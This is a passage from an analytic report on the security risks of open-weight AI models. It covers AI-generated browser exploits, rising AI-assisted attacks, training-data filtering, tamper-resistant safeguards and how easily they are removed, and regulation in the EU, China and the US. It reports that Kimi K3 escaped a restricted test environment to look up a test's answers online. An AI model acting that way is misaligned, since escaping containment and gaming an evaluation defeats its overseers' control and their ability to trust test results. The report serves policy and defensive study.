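Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could do this too. For Epoch AI, they tested GLM-5.3 on the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public at the time of each release. The model produced a working attack on each version for about $1,000. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and passwords just by getting the user to visit a web page.

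An attacker starting from nothing might have to spend more than $1,000. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, which included building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without achieving a successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

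That may not protect browsers for long. Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better at this kind of work, although Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. If developers publish fixes at a steady rate and each fix goes into the next weekly update, five-sevenths of the fixes, or about 71 per cent, would be public for more than two days before the update came out. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 two days to build an attack.

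A longer lag for future models wouldn't solve this problem, because attackers already have GLM-5.3 and developers publish new fixes every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, then delivering them faster. This matters more when defenders use AI to find flaws, since a company that fixes 423 bugs in a month may also be publishing hundreds of clues for attackers. The researchers do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

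### The attacks of autumn 2026

By June, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers combined software originally made for testing an organisation's security with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

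Three weeks earlier, British officials had said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, familiar weaknesses faster. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) supports that reading, describing the weaknesses as "low sophistication and well understood".

Other countries also reported more attacks. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches. Separate attacks could have risen less than reports, since one breach at a shared supplier can affect many organisations. On 5 December the FBI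 warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, *Newsweek* reported.

Much of this evidence concerns AI in general, not open-weight models:

| Evidence | Which models? | Real attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Firefox experiments | Open-weight | No |
| Irregular's simulated attacks | Open-weight | No |
| Discussions on Russian-language forums | Open-weight | Not shown, only interest |
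| The NCSC's November report | Open models or illegally resold access | Yes |
| Japan's breach reports | Unclear | Yes, but AI's role is uncertain |
| The FBI's December warning | AI in general | Yes |

Open-weight models can carry out serious attacks in tests, and the NCSC sees them as one reason real attacks have become cheaper. It isn't clear how much smaller the rise would have been without them, because some attackers would have bought more access from illegal resellers instead.

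### Would good security practice be enough?

The NCSC says that following established good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. On this view, organisations mainly need the basic measures that many of them have put off, rather than a special defence against AI. The software used in the recent attacks is also fairly easy to detect, although later versions may be stealthier.

This is good advice for any single organisation, but less reassuring for a whole country. Good practice includes installing updates promptly, but in Verizon's data 8 per cent of the flaws attackers were already using were still unpatched after a year. An AI agent can also cheaply search many organisations for ones that have fallen behind. The NCSC's evidence may also omit the best attacks, since investigators are more likely to notice noisy ones.

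AISI's December test is another reason for caution, because the strongest models got through a simulated network that had many of the controls security specialists recommend, including a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. Human defenders might have stopped them. On the day AISI published the result, the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Basic precautions may stop nearly all attacks in 2026 but still not be enough against the open-weight models of 2027.

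### Where defence takes longer

Some computers are much harder to update than a browser. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, an industry specialist argues that cheap open-weight hacking tools are most dangerous for industrial systems and connected devices, such as security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls. Owners often don't know which devices they have and seldom update them. If a factory installs updates once a year, a fix could go uninstalled for almost 12 months, which is longer than the published lag before frontier capabilities reach hobbyists.

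Biological defences can take even longer. Toner suggests screening orders for sensitive materials, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding outbreak detection. She says she isn't an expert and offers these as examples of the scale of effort needed.

COVID-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally quickly by historical standards. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, almost 11 months later. Making and giving enough doses took much longer. Even 11 months is longer than the lag most researchers have measured for the best open-weight models.

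Developers can't make a vaccine for a new germ until they know what it is, so preparation has to rely on factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine and on equipment that works against many diseases. A government could order masks within weeks of a warning, but might wait much longer for delivery if other countries wanted them too.

Regulation can take even longer than medicine. More than 23 years after researchers rebuilt poliovirus from mail-order DNA, the United States still did not require screening of private orders. If screening has to begin after a dangerous model appears, several months will probably not be enough.

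In biology, however, attackers may also need longer. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help beginners make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of offering meaningful help. Yet mid-2025 models made no clear difference to beginners' success in the laboratory trial with 153 people. The time it takes to learn laboratory work could therefore give defenders longer than the lag alone suggests, but nobody knows how much longer, and AI may shorten that learning time.

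### Can stronger models make up for a short lag?

Defenders with early access can use a stronger model than most attackers have, and this can save far more time than a slightly longer lag would. A backlog of 1,260 flaws would take three and a half years to clear at Mozilla's earlier rate of 30 fixes a month, but about three months at April's rate. Some flaws are harder to fix than others, and Mozilla might not be able to sustain April's rate, but no plausible delay in publishing weights would save as much time.

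A better model speeds up some stages of defence more than others. It can find a flaw in hours, but a hospital may still need weeks to test the update that fixes it and find a safe time to restart its machines. Once flaws can be found quickly, installing updates takes up most of the remaining time.

The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker whose agent fails can usually try again, whereas a defender whose agent wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers may cause serious harm. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. Futurescot reports that the NCSC hopes AI agents will eventually look for weaknesses and contain breaches at machine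 speed.

Many defenders also can't use the strongest models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to organisations chosen by closed-model companies. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this argument, but GLM-5.3 could still help small teams left out of early-access programmes. Those teams may only be able to start preparing once such a model is released, which is also when large defenders lose their head start.

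Toner thinks the adaptation buffer is better than trying to stop the spread indefinitely, but warns that it could fail. It could be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Fast progress could also produce several dangers at once, leaving the same governments and companies to prepare for all of them. Something like this was already happening in computer security in 2026. Organisations were still dealing with the flaws that April's models had found when AISI reported the next jump in December.

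Toner applies the argument only to misuse. She is much less hopeful that time to prepare would protect people from losing control of AI, because they have often adapted to new tools that criminals could use but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

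## Can the developers who give their models away be asked or made to hold back?

Defenders have until a company publishes weights comparable to a frontier model's to prepare for what that model can do. Hobbyists don't train near-frontier models but download them, and the best available come from four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba (which names its models Qwen) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Amazon, Google and Nvidia also give models away, but theirs are generally further behind. Moonshot has already held something back voluntarily. The Chinese government could probably make all four companies stop publishing weights, but American and European law can do much less about weights published in China.

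### Why companies give weights away

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without paying its developer, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Chinese companies still benefit. Start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that an open release attracts investors and skilled staff. Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many customers while training the next model. People who run a model on their own computers don't use the developer's chips. Alibaba can also hope that Qwen users will buy its cloud services.

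The Chinese government benefits too, because open models spread Chinese technology and put pressure on American companies' prices. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees describes this as a deliberate strategy. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidised computing power help developers bear heavy losses.

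Interconnects argues that economics alone determines the supply of open models. It expected Chinese developers to start running short of money as early as late 2026, with the effects showing in their models three to nine months later. If so, releases could stop without anyone restricting them, though the state might keep paying if the chairmen are right.

### Is the supply already shrinking?

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This is partly a return to the company's earlier practice. The previous version, from August, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had ever published, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (PyTorchKR, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*).

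Alibaba also plans to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026). These are the models a hobbyist with a single gaming card might be able to run. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so keeping it closed mainly affects companies and people who rent servers.

Developers are also tightening their licences. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, and the House chairmen write that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. Such terms bring in money from companies, but they give hobbyists little reason to worry and do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

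### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot has gone further than the other three in trying to make a model less dangerous before release. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model's hacking skills kept improving, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training material and to security exercises in the later stage, when the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming.

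It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux, allowing three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
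| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal worked, but its effect was small. The extra training raised the score by 47.7 points instead of 57.2, so the company gave up about a sixth of the gain. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, since a model that is good with code can also find its flaws. The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, so it would have kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. General coding ability doesn't seem to have suffered badly. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

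Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The promise is useful because outsiders can check releases against it, but the level it permits rises whenever closed models improve. It therefore offers some protection against dangers that defenders can stay ahead of with stronger models, but none against dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, since a model three months behind the frontier can still be able to do catastrophic harm. The comparison with closed models also ignores a difference in safeguards, because the public versions of those models have protections that their developers can enforce.

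One developer can achieve little by holding back alone. Anyone disappointed by the trimmed Kimi model could download DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's own test.

### Filtering from the start

Removing material before training begins can work much better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and they found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

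They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Refusal training is much weaker because it leaves the knowledge in place, and AISI says people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool, so filtering does least to stop people who already know where to look. The filtered models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science.

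Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Many of the dangerous facts in biology are in specialised documents that a general chatbot seldom needs, whereas the knowledge used in hacking is also used throughout ordinary programming. If so, filtering works best on one of the clearest fixed dangers, which is a good reason to ask every open-weight developer to do it.

### Safeguards that resist removal

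Other researchers have tried to change a finished model so that further training can't easily undo its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported a method that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al.) re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the tests could make the protection fail. People who download the weights can also keep trying new attacks for years, including ones the developer never thought to test.

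A developer can also test how dangerous its model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, and at most slightly better in biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the models.

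That is a more relevant test than asking the unmodified model to do something harmful and recording its refusal. But the result depends on the training methods known at the time. Kimi K3 scored 33 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, and within about three months more training had produced a version that scored 81 per cent. A worst-case test of K3 in July would have needed a very large budget to show that the model could reach that score.

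The simplest request is that developers wait longer before releasing their weights. If every developer waited three more months than it does now, a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability would become seven to ten months. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Each company has a commercial reason not to wait while its rivals publish, so a longer delay would probably need an agreement among the four or an order from the Chinese government.

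### What European law reaches

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. It excuses developers from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open licence. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

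The Act applies to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, and posting weights on a public website can count. From August 2026 the European Commission could fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. But collecting a fine from a developer with no staff or sales in Europe would be difficult. The threshold also leaves out some important models. Training DeepSeek R1 took less than half the threshold number of calculations, so the model would count only if the Commission designated it for other reasons.

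Withdrawing a model doesn't erase the copies people have already downloaded. The EU's AI Act also exempts people who use AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes from its duties for users. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third as much computing power as the original training took, which is far more than a hobbyist with a gaming card will use.

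### What Beijing could do

Chinese rules matter most because they bind the companies that publish the best weights. Rules from 2023 regulate AI services offered to the public inside China but barely address weights that foreigners download. Webster argues that the government could stop a release by legal or other means, and that it must therefore have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and better safeguards against loss of control.

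Webster doubts that the Chinese government fears dissidents with downloaded models, because it already watches the platforms they would need to reach the public. He thinks hacking that threatens China's own interests is more likely to change the government's mind. In August, he could point to an American and British assessment that had found recent Chinese models well behind at hacking.

By then Chinese officials were already discussing restrictions. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of controlled technologies, with 23 additions in AI according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The draft would ban exporting AI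 technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws.

It's unclear how this would affect open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through a developer's online service. Under a strict reading, the draft could therefore push companies to sell access instead of publishing weights. It would cover only specialised hacking tools if read narrowly, and not general models, even those that hack well. Chinese analysts told the Global Times that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

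The Chinese government seems to want mainly to keep valuable technology and security tools from rivals, not to protect strangers from misuse. Both aims could lead to the same rule, but it wouldn't affect copies that people outside China already have.

### What Congress has proposed

The House chairmen's report is about companies that use Chinese models, and its three main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would record what AI a product contains.

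Unusually, these measures could reach some copies already downloaded, because a contractor would have to find and replace any Chinese model in its systems. They would not apply to a model on a hobbyist's computer. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme, and a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeed, hobbyists will have more suppliers.

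Three other proposals would regulate frontier developers directly. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others.

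An American regulator with these powers could probably keep Amazon from publishing a dangerous model. It could also try to stop American sites such as Hugging Face from hosting a Chinese one, but Moonshot could still post the weights on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. American evaluators are also unlikely to get permission to work in Moonshot's Beijing offices.

| Measure | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach copies already downloaded? |
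|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU, though enforcement may be hard | No, in practice |
| China's draft export list | No, but it covers the Chinese companies that matter most | No |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Indirectly, by taking away customers | Yes, at federal contractors and in sensitive infrastructure |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly through American hosts and customers | A ban on release would come too late |
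| MONITOR Act | The same | The same |
| SAFE AI Act | The same, and a foreign company might ignore a damages claim | Victims might have a claim, but nobody could recall the copies |

### Should anyone want the releases to stop?

A person who runs a model at home doesn't have to send medical notes or private letters to a company. AISI also values open weights because no provider can change or withdraw them. That advantage became more obvious in 2026, when the US government made Anthropic suspend two closed models. People who favour limits can answer that a rule aimed at the few most capable models would still allow small ones, which are good enough for most private uses. That answer is fairly convincing for letters, but less so for a hospital or law firm that needs the best model it can keep on its own servers.

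Research is a stronger argument for releasing weights than it first appears, because some safety work, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without them. Developers could instead lend weights to approved researchers, but they would then choose who examined their products and might leave out their toughest critics.

Open models are also cheap. AISI looked at hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time. It estimated from the developers' advertised prices that each task cost $15.17 with Claude and $6.12 with GLM, though hosting companies may charge different amounts. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek later raised its prices. Lower prices help small companies compete with large ones, but they also help criminals, so the low price of hacking with open models does little to settle whether developers should hold them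 back.

The argument about concentrated power is the hardest to answer. Interconnects expects governments and other institutions to turn to open models as they realise how much a few companies could otherwise control. Published weights let many people use a powerful model without anyone's permission. But only those with enough chips can make the next one, and a handful of companies still decide what to publish.

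The first argument for limits is that developers cannot undo a mistaken release. According to the House chairmen, people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a free Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Loss of control is another concern. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a test's answers online. Each person who runs a copy has to contain such behaviour without the developer's help.

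Moonshot replies that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Interconnects objects that a ban would fail. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of customers, so if the United States banned such models, another country would eventually train and publish one.

A ban on open weights could be useful even if it eventually failed, because a year's delay would let a government order vaccine equipment or bring in DNA screening. For most current uses, the benefits of open models seem large and the marginal risk modest. The case for limits is much stronger for a capability that could kill many people before anyone could respond. A rule could require filtering and worst-case tests for that capability before release, without banning open weights.

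### What would the lag be if the releases stopped?

If the Chinese companies alone stopped giving their models away, hobbyists would turn to the next supplier. By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, that supplier would have been Amazon, and the best downloadable model would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The lag might have grown afterwards, because American companies would have had less competition to match.

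If everyone stopped, hobbyists would have to wait for someone to train a comparable model independently. Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it halves every six to nine months, roughly the rates for image recognition and GPT-2:

- A company with $10 million would need 1.7 to 2.5 years.
- A volunteer project with $500,000 would need 3.8 to 5.7 years.
- A hobbyist with $10,000 would need 6.6 to 10 years.

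The first two groups would also have to publish the result before hobbyists benefited. These figures could be too low if developers stopped publishing their methods along with their weights. They could also be too high, because people would still have every model released so far. The rise from 33 to 81 per cent on Moonshot's test came from further training of a model that anyone can now download. That training took a company's computing power, but much less than training a new model would.

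Copying a closed model through *distillation* could be faster. The copier asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The House chairmen write that federal investigators found Chinese developers using fake accounts to do this to American models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

The copy may lack the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so its model's answers would contain few examples to learn from. Tests by American and British agencies are consistent with this. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest closed models, which the agencies tested without their usual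 safeguards, did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But Kimi K3 may have been weak at this for other reasons.

Distillation would probably keep well-funded companies within months of the frontier on ordinary tasks. Interconnects argues that distillation helps Chinese developers but isn't what determines how far behind they are, so stopping it might not set them back much further. A hobbyist could copy a narrow skill for a few hundred dollars, but not a whole frontier model.

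Theft would be the fastest way for frontier capabilities to reach hobbyists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, identified 38 ways to steal weights. Most thieves able to rob a leading developer, such as a foreign intelligence service, would have good reason to keep the weights to themselves. But if one posted them online, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the lag could fall from years to days. Hobbyists might even get a model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to release.
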